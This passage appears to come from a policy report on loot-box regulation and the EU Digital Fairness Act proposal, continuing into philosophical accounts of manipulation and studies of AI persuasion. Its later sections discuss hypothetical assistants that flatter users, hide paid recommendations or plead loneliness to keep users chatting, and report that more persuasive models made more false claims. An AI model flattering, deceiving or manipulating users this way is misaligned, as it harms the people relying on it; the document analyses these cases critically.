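A company may understand a loot-box ban and still ignore it because it has calculated that obeying would cost more. Suppose, for illustration, that a game earns €2 million a year from loot boxes in one country. The publisher receives €1.4 million after the app store takes 30%. If selling the same items at fixed prices would bring the publisher half as much, the loot boxes earn it an extra €700,000 a year.

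Let *F* be the fine and *p* the probability that the authorities detect and fine the publisher in a given year. The expected annual fine is *pF*, so compliance pays only if *p* is greater than €700,000/*F*.

| Fine | Yearly detection rate above which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| €800,000, the maximum threatened in Belgium | 87.5% |
| €1.6 million, if the fine doubles because minors are involved | 43.75% |
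| €7 million | 10% |
| €10 million, the combined limit in the Dutch order against EA | 7% |

At the basic Belgian maximum, the authorities would have to catch the publisher in almost nine years out of ten to deter it. If players bought nothing at fixed prices, the boxes would be worth the full €1.4 million, and even certain detection would not make compliance more profitable. If the authorities fined two of the 82 games each year, a detection rate of about 2.4%, the fine would have to exceed €28.7 million to deter this publisher.

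The calculation leaves out prison sentences, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. These probably matter most to large companies with local offices and famous brands, and the companies that left Belgium fit that description. A small publisher on another continent has less to fear from a Belgian prosecutor and may never pay the full €800,000.

It also assumes that a fine follows detection, which is often untrue. The Dutch regulator's penalty against EA would have begun only if the company had not complied within three weeks of the order, and enforcement of South Korea's disclosure law also starts with an order to correct. Under such a system, a publisher that stops as soon as it receives the order pays nothing, so its best strategy is to sell boxes until then, however likely detection is. A legislator could remove this advantage by making companies hand over past revenue from unlawful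 boxes, or by basing the fine on turnover.

### Bad definitions or too little money

These failures may have occurred because the legal definitions were poor, so companies either fell outside them or could reasonably dispute that they applied. Or the definitions may have been adequate, but the authorities lacked the money and staff to enforce them. Xiao and Lund favour the second explanation for Belgium, arguing that an agency set up to watch casinos would need much more support to also police a games industry made up of many small foreign companies.

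The Belgian evidence mostly suggests that the definition was not the main problem. If it had been, most of the 82 games should have been doubtful cases like Wild Rift, but even a much stricter count leaves a large majority. The Antwerp court readily accepted that paid boxes are illegal. None of the four games examined in the regulator's 2018 report went on selling paid boxes in Belgium, although EA had removed those in Battlefront II before the report. The companies behind Roblox and Empires & Puzzles also acted once their games received attention. The same definition applied to the games that changed and those that did not, and the main visible difference was whether they had received attention.

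That comparison is imperfect, because the games in the 2018 report came from large Western companies that might have complied anyway. Karhulahti points out that nobody has asked the other publishers why they continued. Some may have thought that a regulator's report was not law, or may never have heard of it.

Money is also only a partial explanation. Playing 100 games for an hour each takes a researcher about 100 hours, although Xiao and Lund took months to examine and record each of their samples. A small regulator could afford to find the violations. Prosecuting companies abroad is much more expensive, and extra staff would not stop players from using a virtual private network.

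Wording mattered more in the Netherlands and China. The Dutch regulator had the resources to pursue EA for almost four years but lost because the court assessed the packs as part of the whole football game. Chinese companies published odds as the law required but put them where few players would see them. Britain's disclosure rules were clear enough, but nobody with the power to enforce them did so.

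Belgium could cheaply test which reading is right. The regulator could randomly choose half the games that still sell loot boxes, send their publishers a deadline for removing the boxes and a credible threat of prosecution, and repeat the count six months later. If the boxes disappeared mainly from those games, the ban had lacked enforcement. If the publishers instead argued that their boxes were not games of chance, improving the definition would matter more than increasing the enforcement budget.

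## Consumer law as the alternative to the gambling test

In May 2024, two years after the Dutch gambling regulator lost its case against EA, the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) fined Epic Games about €1.1 million over Fortnite, a shooting game popular with children. ACM objected to the game's shop, which told children to "Get it now" and hurried them with countdown timers, some of them false. Epic disputed the decision. The case did not involve loot boxes, but ACM had a much simpler task than the gambling regulator. It had to show that Epic had sold to children unfairly, but it did not have to find chance or a prize, or decide whether the shop was separate from the rest of the game.

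South Korea also relied on consumer law to penalize Nexon, as did the FTC in part of its case over Genshin Impact. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would explicitly apply consumer law to loot boxes. Consumer rules range from broad bans on unfairness to bans on a single sales trick, and Japan chose a narrow one.

### Japan's action against complete gacha

In a complete gacha, players paid for random draws, and those who collected a full set of items received a rarer item that the draws did not contain. In May 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that the practice was illegal under a 1962 law against excessive premiums and misleading advertising. It relied in particular on an existing rule against "card matching", or rewarding customers for collecting a set of different pictures or symbols.

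The agency reasoned that the item from an ordinary draw is what the player paid for, so it is not a premium. The reward for completing a set is a premium because the company offers it as an extra to make her keep buying. Ordinary gacha therefore stayed lawful. The largest mobile game companies, including GREE and DeNA, promised to drop complete gacha before the agency's revised guidance took effect on 1 July 2012.

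There was good reason to single out this mechanic, because it can mislead players about the cost of completing a set. Suppose a set has ten equally likely items and each draw costs €2. A player needs about 6.5 draws on average to find five different items, which costs about €13. The other five take another 22.8 draws and cost about €46, because more and more of her draws produce duplicates. The tenth item alone takes ten draws on average. A player who has half the set may think she has paid half the cost, when on average she has paid less than a quarter of it.

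Companies could easily tell what the ban covered and complied within weeks, but they kept the draws and removed only the reward for completing the set. Players could still spend without limit on one rare character. After an outcry over such spending in the game Granblue Fantasy in early 2016, its publisher, Cygames, let players choose a character after 300 draws, which the 2012 rule did not require. In the earlier example of a €2 box with a 1% chance of the wanted item, that guarantee would cap spending at €600. It would help the unluckiest 5% of buyers a great deal, but would lower the average cost only from €200 to about €190.

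### How the EU decides that a practice is unfair

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much broader, because its general clause covers every commercial practice towards consumers. An authority must follow three steps to apply the clause.

The authority first asks whether the company fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that people can reasonably expect from an honest business in its field. It then identifies the relevant consumer, normally the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. If a practice targets a group, the authority considers an average member of that group instead. It does the same if the company could foresee that the practice would distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

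Finally, the authority asks whether the practice appreciably impairs that person's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes or is likely to cause her to take a commercial decision she would not otherwise have taken. Lawyers call this material distortion.

Suppose a football game hides the odds of its packs behind a small button. The authority could argue that a careful publisher would show them at the point of sale, as some industry codes already call for. It could consider an average 12-year-old if the game is aimed at children. The last step is the hardest, because the publisher can reply that the child would have bought the pack even knowing the odds. The authority does not have to prove what any particular child would have done, but it needs some reason to think the hidden odds made a difference.

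The directive also offers shorter routes to finding a breach. It has separate rules on misleading practices and on aggressive ones, such as undue pressure. It also has a blacklist that includes directly urging children to buy, so telling them to "Get it now" could break the law without proof that it had changed anyone's mind.

The average consumer is an awkward standard for loot boxes because, like the Dutch court's focus on how most players behave, it draws attention away from the few people who spend the most. Those people could count as a vulnerable group, but an authority would have to show that they are clearly identifiable and that the harm was foreseeable. A publisher's sales records might help to prove both. The EU's Court of Justice also softened the average-consumer standard in 2024 by accepting, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, that cognitive biases can impair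 an average consumer's decisions.

### How the FTC decides that a practice is unfair

In the United States, a practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress wrote this test into the Act in 1994. Deception is a separate ground, and the FTC often alleges both.

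The largest case about a game also involved Fortnite. In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC alleged that confusing button layouts had led players to buy items by accident, and that the company had let children spend their parents' money without permission. The injury was large in total, though most single charges were small. Players could not easily avoid charges from pressing the wrong button, and accidental purchases have no obvious benefit to weigh against the injury.

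Loot boxes are harder cases for the FTC because an adult who knows the odds can avoid the loss by not buying, and a publisher can argue that the purchases let millions of others play free. The FTC's case is stronger if the buyer is a child or the company has hidden the price behind several currencies. Because the American test explicitly considers a practice's benefits, while the European one focuses on whether the company distorted a decision, a company could more easily defend the same loot box under American law by showing that it pays for a popular free game.

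Resale value and the amount of skill the surrounding game requires decided the gambling cases, but neither test depends on them. As is usual with general clauses, however, an authority must argue each case from the beginning.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposal, COM(2026) 1100, would keep the European test and add specific rules that apply without it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would repeal the 2005 directive and re-enact most of it as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Chapter III, a new chapter on digital fairness, would add nearly twenty obligations. Under Article 5(4)(c), breaking any of them would be unfair in itself, so an authority would not have to assess diligence, the average consumer or material distortion.

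The loot-box rules in Article 15 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act cover virtual items that offer random rewards in return for payment, Evans reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes* (2026). Under the leaked draft quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), companies "shall not offer paid-for variable reward systems to minors", and the published proposal largely matches it. For adults, Evans mentions spending limits, published odds and an off switch.

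The proposal would ban selling minors a competitive advantage or a way past an artificial obstacle, which players call pay-to-win and pay-to-progress. Article 14 would require any item priced in a virtual currency that players buy to show its value in real money. It would also keep paid currency off in products aimed at minors until a parent approved it. Petrov notes that these rules do not settle how a game with both adult and teenage players should handle purchases needed to progress, or whether switching off a currency would also freeze coins that a child already owns.

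When there is no direct price, the currency rule requires the publisher to calculate one from what the player paid, leaving out bulk bonuses. Suppose a publisher sells 1,000 coins for €10, and 2,000 coins plus a bonus of 500 for €20. An item that costs 1,000 coins would show a price of €10, although a player who bought the larger bundle paid only €8 for it.

### Interfaces, the blacklist and circumvention

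Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act already contains similar wording, but it binds only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law covers. The new rule would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a game publisher that runs no platform.

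The annex of banned designs would start with ten entries, and the Commission could add more by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until now, only the European Parliament and the Council could change the blacklist, through a full legislative procedure.

A shorter provision, Article 3(3), may matter as much as the list. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), it clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of decision the unfairness test protects. Courts have long read that term broadly, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held that it covers a decision to enter a shop. But if the law named continued use, an authority would no longer have to argue that a company can treat users unfairly without taking more money from them. That matters most for free products,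 including companion chatbots that press people to stay.

Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with Chapter III. Publishers have designed around gambling laws in Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands, and none of those laws has stopped a redesign in this way. An authority could use the article against a publisher that provides an off switch and then shows a pop-up every hour asking the player to turn loot boxes back on.

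### Which redesigns the proposal would close

Article 15 is also an element-based test. It requires payment and a random reward, so a publisher could still try to avoid the test by removing one of them. The table compares the proposal with the designs that publishers have used and the arguments that have protected them.

| Design or argument | Likely position under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Players cannot trade or sell the items | Covered, because resale value is irrelevant |
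| The packs are part of a game of skill | Covered, because no element concerns the rest of the game |
| Players pay in coins bought with money | Covered, and Article 14 would show the price |
| Nearly worthless credits with "free" boxes, as in Overwatch | Probably covered as a disguised payment, with Article 29 in reserve |
| A paid season pass that lets players earn boxes | Unclear |
| A box that shows its contents before payment | Unclear |
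| A free box for watching an advertisement | Probably outside Article 15 |
| Odds for a whole tier of items | Allowed if each tier counts as one type of item |

Payment is the easier of the two elements to remove. In Wild Rift, players bought a season pass and then earned the energy that opened the boxes. A strict reading of "paid-for" would cover only draws that players pay for directly, which would exclude the pass. Article 29 might prevent that, but an authority would need a way to distinguish evasion from compliance, since a publisher that replaces its boxes with fixed-price items has also changed its product because of the law. A sensible test would be whether the player still ends up paying to take part in a draw, as she does if she buys the pass mainly for the energy but not if she buys a costume that she chose.

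Publishers are also likely to turn to loyalty points, which the currency rule excludes. A publisher could sell an ordinary item and award points with it that players then spend in the shop. Blizzard did something similar in China in 2017, when it sold in-game currency and gave loot boxes as a bonus.

A loot box given for watching an advertisement involves no money, so the ban for minors would probably not apply. The general clause would still apply, and Article 3(3) should make it easier to argue that the game distorted a decision to keep playing, but the authority would again have to prove all three steps.

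The disclosure rule may have a simpler weakness. Mobilegamer.biz's account of the leaked draft refers to the odds for each item, while Petrov describes the published proposal as requiring the types of item and the odds for each type. If "legendary" counts as a type, a publisher could keep giving one figure for all legendary items. Parliament could fix this by requiring the odds for every item, which would cost publishers almost nothing because their software already contains the numbers.

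### What a fine of 6% could change

According to recital 5, cited by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission wants to enforce some of these rules itself and can do so only if they apply directly, which is why they take the form of a regulation. Under Articles 30 and 35, it could investigate the largest cross-border infringements and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cases that national authorities bring jointly, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

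A maximum fine of 6% of worldwide turnover grows with the company, unlike Belgium's €800,000 maximum. Obeying the law is more profitable if the probability of a maximum fine in a given year is greater than the extra yearly profit from unlawful boxes divided by that fine. If the extra profit is 1% of turnover, the Commission would have to impose the maximum fine about one year in six, rising to every other year if it is 3%. Above 6%, even a maximum fine every year would be less than the extra profit.

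Because the ban covers only sales to minors, *g* should be small for most companies. But the Commission would have to be willing to bring such cases against dozens of mobile publishers, many without an office in the EU. The package of proposals would help a little by requiring companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, according to The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Officials would then have an EU address to send the letter to, which Belgium's regulator often lacked.

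### The PEGI problem

The ban for minors depends on deciding which players and games it covers, and this is where the proposal faces the most difficulty. The stricter rules would apply if a company is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18, or if the game is directed at minors. Petrov reports that marketing, account data and age ratings such as PEGI's could serve as evidence of whom a game is for. The recitals of the leaked draft treated minors as a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it.

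Without the audience condition, a publisher could protect itself by never asking players their age. Without the knowledge condition, it could sell boxes to a player who had entered her age as 17, as long as most of the game's other players were adults.

The difficulty comes from PEGI's 16 rating for new games with paid random items, which took effect in June 2026 and raised EA Sports FC's rating from 3 to 16. Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation read the proposal as treating every game rated below 18 as directed at children. On that reading, a game that sells packs gets a 16 rating, which is meant to warn parents about loot boxes, and that rating then classes the game as directed at children and bars it from selling packs.

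The publisher could avoid the problem with an 18 rating, but PEGI reserves that rating mostly for content such as extreme violence, which a football game doesn't have. If PEGI rated the game 18 for its card packs alone, 16-year-olds would lose access to a game that is otherwise suitable for small children.

The Scottish Games Network makes the best argument against using ratings this way. Ratings show whom a game is suitable for, not whom it is aimed at. A lorry-driving simulator may be suitable for a three-year-old, but its players are mostly adults. Legally, the objection can be answered, because the proposal appears to treat a rating as evidence, which a company could rebut with figures about its actual players. But this may not matter much in practice, because a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover will probably not rely on winning an argument about evidence. Its lawyers may tell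 it to treat a 16 rating as a ban.

Parliament and the Council could solve most of this by applying the ban to players instead of whole games. A 30-year-old who had proved her age could then buy packs in a game rated 16, but a 15-year-old could not. The words "to minors" in the leaked Article 15 allow that reading. But this approach would require reliable age checks, and the proposal does not oblige companies to collect extra personal data. Parliament and the Council could instead rely on the 25% threshold and stop treating a rating as evidence if loot boxes are the only reason for it. That would avoid the circular reasoning, but somebody would have to measure every game's audience, and the publisher would hold most of the data.

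Germany's games industry association objects that the same bans would cover a six-year-old and a 17-year-old. The criticism is fair, and lawmakers could set the limit at 16 instead. PEGI's new rating uses that age, as does the FTC's settlement over Genshin Impact, which lets younger players buy boxes with a parent's consent. A limit of 16 would also make the PEGI label consistent with the law, because the ban would cover only players too young for a game rated 16.

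### Objections to the rules on games

In a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), the trade bodies warn that the proposal would leave "fewer games and less choice". Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026) reports more specific objections from two companies whose games earn money from in-app purchases.

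Ilkka Paananen, who runs Supercell, argues that a price in euros is only "a guess", because players buy the same currency in different bundles and offers. He is right that the figure will often differ from what a player paid. In the example above, it is €2 too high for the player who bought in bulk. But under the proposal, every game would calculate the figure the same way, and it would err towards showing too high a price. A publisher could remove the difference by selling its coins at one rate.

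Paananen also points out that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and expects fewer free games if it becomes harder to charge the rest. Free games are a real benefit, and the FTC's test would count them. But about one player in twenty pays for everyone, and a few of them probably pay far more than the others. Whether free games for the majority justify this depends on who those spenders are. The proposal settles this question for minors and leaves adults to decide for themselves.

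Todd Green, the president of King, which makes Candy Crush, expects companies to struggle to tell whether the rules cover ordinary features such as progression mechanics. This criticism seems strongest for pay-to-progress. Candy Crush sells extra moves to players who run out just before finishing a level, and an authority would have to decide whether the level is artificially difficult or simply hard. Article 15 is much less open to this criticism because a publisher always knows whether its software makes a random draw.

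Ukie, the British trade body, objects that blanket restrictions take decisions away from parents. The currency rule partly addresses this, since a parent could switch the currency on. The loot-box ban would leave no choice to a parent who thinks a few packs at Christmas are harmless. However, few British parents set technical spending limits, so a rule that depends on parents acting would protect few children.

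### Objections to the legal design

Before the proposal appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents technology companies, argued that the problems stem from inconsistent enforcement rather than gaps in the law. There is evidence for this. Belgium's definition was clear, but most publishers ignored it. In September 2026, the EU's network of consumer authorities also used existing rules to begin a coordinated action over in-game currencies against companies including King and Supercell.

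SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the German government's advisory council on consumer affairs, replies that "enforcement can only be as good as the rules to be enforced". It cites the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns, whose exclusions make its scope unclear. Each argument holds for different rules. Clearer wording would help with interfaces, where the law overlaps and contradicts itself. For loot boxes, the power to fine a company across the EU probably matters more than the new definition. The proposal contains both, so the choice is less stark than DIGITALEUROPE suggests.

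Academic lawyers mostly support the aims and criticise how the proposal would achieve them. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the blacklist, but the proposal limits it to digital practices. They would extend it to the whole list, since companies also invent unfair sales methods in shops. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises the opposite concern, that the power may be too broad. Under the EU treaties, only the legislature may decide the essential elements of a law, and a company could argue that an outright ban on a common design is an essential element. The Commission could answer that Article 10 already forbids manipulative interfaces and that a new blacklist entry only names one. That answer should work for a new kind of countdown timer, but it would be weaker for a design that many people do not regard as manipulative.

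There is also disagreement about who counts as vulnerable. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory (2026), an academic project on EU platform law, recommended that exploiting "digital vulnerability" should count as a breach of professional diligence. On this view, a company that tracks and tests its users has an advantage over all of them, not only over children or people who are ill. Article 5(3) of the proposal goes less far, recognising personal circumstances only when they are "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A player with a gambling disorder might qualify, but one who is bored, tired and slightly over budget at midnight almost certainly would not, even though a well-timed offer may work best then.

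Gambling companies have a different complaint, that the proposal does not exclude gambling. *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the lotteries' association wants an exclusion. The overlap between gambling law and the proposal might matter in Belgium, where paid loot boxes are illegal for adults too. The 2005 directive leaves national gambling licensing rules unchanged. If the final regulation does the same, Belgium could keep its ban, and a publisher there would have to pass both the gambling test and the consumer-law test.

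Consumer groups wanted more protection for adults than the proposal offers. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, published in March 2026 by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asked for a ban on paid loot boxes and premium currencies for players of all ages. Under the proposal, an adult set on one rare item would face the same expected cost as before. She could switch the boxes off, but she would have to do so before she started chasing the item, and if parents' habits are a guide, few people will set such controls in advance. Parliament could protect her better without a ban by having the boxes switched off by default for adults as well.

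## Manipulation, persuasion, deception and addictive design

The proposed Digital Fairness Act's ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers would be harder to apply than its loot-box rules, because people disagree about what manipulation is. Philosophers have offered several definitions, and each would require an authority to prove something different.

### Four kinds of influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines persuasion in the strict sense as changing someone's mind by giving reasons she can reflect on and evaluate. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer shoppers stay out later and bring in more commission, or offers overtime pay they can turn down. If she puts a gun to their heads, she coerces them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option.

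Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief. A companion chatbot that claims to have grown up in Leeds deceives a user who believes it, even if the claim doesn't affect any of her decisions.

Manipulation means, roughly, steering someone by interfering with how she makes up her mind. For example, during a disagreement, a man might subtly mention something unrelated that his partner still feels guilty about, to wear down her resolve. He can manipulate her this way without saying anything false or creating a habit.

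Addictive design consists of features, such as endless scrolling, that encourage compulsive or excessive use. The term describes how people use a product, whereas persuasion, deception and manipulation are ways of influencing a belief or decision. A puzzle game with a reward every few minutes may keep a player up until three in the morning even if she understands how it works and it contains nothing false.

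### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. The target either does not notice the influence or misunderstands it, because the manipulator has undermined assumptions the target can normally rely on. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses such as cognitive biases or insecurity, though the definition only requires that the influence be hidden. They exploit these weaknesses more effectively when they know a lot about the target.

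Suppose a woman loves martinis but should not drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing and can take it into account, so they have tempted her without manipulating her. Other friends quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that she worries about her weight. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, but these friends have manipulated her, because she does not know that they influenced her decision.

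The guilt trip is the standard counterexample to defining manipulation as hidden influence. The target usually knows what the other person is trying to do, yet most people would call it manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that if she cannot resist, the other person has coerced her, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on bad reasons. This leaves out the many people who could resist, but only with a lot of effort or distress. A law based on this definition might clear a chatbot because its pleading was obvious.

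### Manipulation as interference with reason

According to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), the dominant view among philosophers is that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Brainwashing would bypass these capacities, because the target's reasoning would play no part. Officials who frighten the public before proposing a security law subvert people's rational capacities, because frightened people give too much weight to safety.

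Gorin rejects this view with a case about trust. A man plans to tell a woman an enormous lie in two months' time. To prepare, he gives her sensible advice, sound arguments and true information until she trusts him. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Her reasoning was sound throughout, but if she later read his journal, she could fairly conclude that he had been manipulating her.

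A defender could reply that she lacked one important fact, his plan, so her reasoning was sound but incomplete. That reply makes concealment the real problem, which brings the view close to that of Susser and colleagues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated with work up to 2026) describes another repair, by Massimo Renzo. He argues that a manipulator uses the target's ability to reason to make her respond badly to her reasons, for example by doing the right thing for the wrong reason, though critics can then ask which reasons count.

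The assistant that hides that its mattress recommendation is paid could work the same way if months of accurate answers had led the user to trust it.

### Manipulation as trickery or pressure

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares manipulating someone to adjusting three levers in their mind: belief, desire and emotion. Ideally, beliefs are true and relevant to the matter at hand, desires match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions fit the situation. People act manipulatively if they try to move a lever away from the setting that they themselves consider ideal for the other person.

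Noggle's definition of manipulation depends on the influencer's own beliefs, as the definition of lying does. Someone who sincerely says that the earth is flat is not lying, and Noggle accepts that an advertiser who believes in his product is not manipulating anyone, although he may be doing something else wrong.

Nagging is the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation is trickery. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day hides nothing and need not create any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Some philosophers therefore treat pressure that falls short of coercion as a separate kind of manipulation. Noggle, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, replies that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts against her better judgement. Trickery and pressure would then both be attempts to get someone to make a mistake. This account fits a user who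 stays up late with an app against her own wishes, but it fits less well when a parent sensibly decides that buying the phone is better than another month of nagging, because the parent has arguably made no mistake.

### What an authority would have to prove

Translated into law, the definitions call for different evidence.

| Legal test | What the authority must prove | Likely evidence | What the test would miss |
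|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The company hid the influence or its purpose | Instructions to the model, notices to users | Open pleading and nagging |
| Mental mechanism | The feature impairs users' reasoning | Psychological experiments | Sound arguments that someone uses to win trust |
| Intent | Someone meant to lead the user astray | Design documents, internal messages | Harm that nobody planned |
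| Effect | The user decided differently because of the feature | Comparison with people who did not encounter it | Attempts that failed |

The list includes effect because manipulation, unlike lying, must succeed to count as manipulation. Susser and colleagues call it a "success concept" and warn that evidence of success may be impossible to get. They therefore concentrate on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The EU's test of material distortion likewise covers likely effects.

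Intent is also hard to establish. Noggle explains that an observer deciding whether Smith manipulated Jones into anger needs to know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle suggests that this is partly why the law punishes fraud and perjury but few other kinds of manipulation. However, a company's intent is easier to investigate than an individual's because its staff write down what a feature is for and measure what it does.

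### Four hard cases

A companion chatbot that answers a user's goodnight by saying it will be lonely may be manipulative even though the user can see the plea. Susser and colleagues count cases in which the target sees the influence but misunderstands it, as when a car-dealership manager threatens her staff with a convincing fake gun. The user makes a similar mistake if she thinks a lonely friend is asking her to stay, when a company has designed the character to lengthen conversations.

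Noggle's definition covers the same plea, which resembles his example of sulking. It is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve. In much the same way, the user gives the chatbot's supposed loneliness too much weight against her need for sleep. A notice that the character has no feelings would correct the user's belief, but she might still feel guilty about leaving.

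An AI assistant can learn to flatter users without its developer intending it. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on users' ratings, users rate agreeable answers higher, and the assistant learns to praise weak business plans. The user gains the same false confidence that a human flatterer would have given her. But Noggle's definition and that of Susser and colleagues both require intent, so the flattery would count as manipulation only if the model itself intended it. Whether models have intentions is a much larger dispute.

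The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. On his view, a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence shows the target any real reasons. A developer who knew about the flattery and released the assistant anyway would fit this description. This definition is probably more useful to lawmakers because it would not require them to find a person who wanted users to be wrong about their business plans.

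A usage streak counts how many days in a row someone has opened an app and resets if they miss a day. The count is accurate and its purpose is obvious, so it conceals little, but it may still exploit a weakness. Susser and colleagues describe how Uber drivers who tried to log off saw messages that they were only $10 short of earning $330, an arbitrary target that took advantage of people's preoccupation with goals. A streak could help one person practise Spanish every day and keep another on an app she is trying to quit. It seems better to treat streaks as addictive design, because a regulator could then ask how much people use the app and whether they want to use it less, without having to show that anyone tricked them.

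Philosophers also disagree about nudges towards medical care. An assistant could tell a frightened patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die, and some evidence suggests that the survival figure makes patients more likely to agree. If the developer chose the survival figure for that reason, Susser and colleagues would probably call it manipulation, because it is a hidden use of a bias, even if the operation is in the patient's interest. Under Noggle's 1996 account, it would be counselling if the developer sincerely believed that the figure moved the patient towards a better decision. Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks manipulation for the target's own good.

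Defenders of nudges argue that doctors cannot avoid framing, since one of the two figures has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds that passengers on a crowded train cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. A rule could require AI assistants to give both figures, which would remove most of the effect without settling this dispute.

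### Facts as the strongest form of influence

The hardest case is a chatbot that says only true things but argues for one side. A barrister does the same, but the jury knows whom she represents and also hears her opponent. A chatbot can do it privately with millions of people. Researchers have measured how well this kind of argument works.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for a fixed position on one of 707 issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the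 same model. Over a third of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers then compared ways to make the models more persuasive. They also checked 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, using an AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. In the table, "post-training" means the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

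| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training, with the same post-training | 1.83 | Increased |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by its developer | 3.50 | Fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing, from at least 12 possible replies, the one that a second model predicted would persuade best (open models) | 2.32 | Fell by 2.2 percentage points |
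| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |

Personalising the argument to the participant, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points. Two established psychological techniques, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. The successful changes mostly led the models to make more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points.

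Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate. The figures for the average condition were 9.4 points and 16.0%. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling one model to make up information led it to make more false claims but did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts quickly probably gets more of them wrong.

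### AI against expert persuaders

Some of the same researchers compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, whom they paid to research the issues (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

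In a later round, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, and its advantage over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

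Changing what people do may require different methods from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but according to the comparison with experts, conversations dense with information were less effective at producing action than at changing opinions.

These experiments make it hard to draw a line between persuasion and manipulation. The most persuasive method was to give people facts and arguments, which is almost the definition of rational persuasion, so a rule against exploiting biases would miss it. But few people can check 37 claims in the 15 minutes a typical conversation took, and some of those claims are false.

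Hackenburg and colleagues considered the possibility that the flood of text overwhelms people's judgement and so subverts their reason. Opinions that people form without much thought usually fade faster than considered ones, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than that of the human persuaders. That is some evidence that people were weighing the arguments, though they may simply have had too little time to think of objections.

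A duty of accuracy would be easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, because a regulator could sample conversations and check the chatbot's claims. It would not cover arguments that are true but one-sided. For those, the user mainly needs to know that someone chose which side the chatbot argues, and who that was.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

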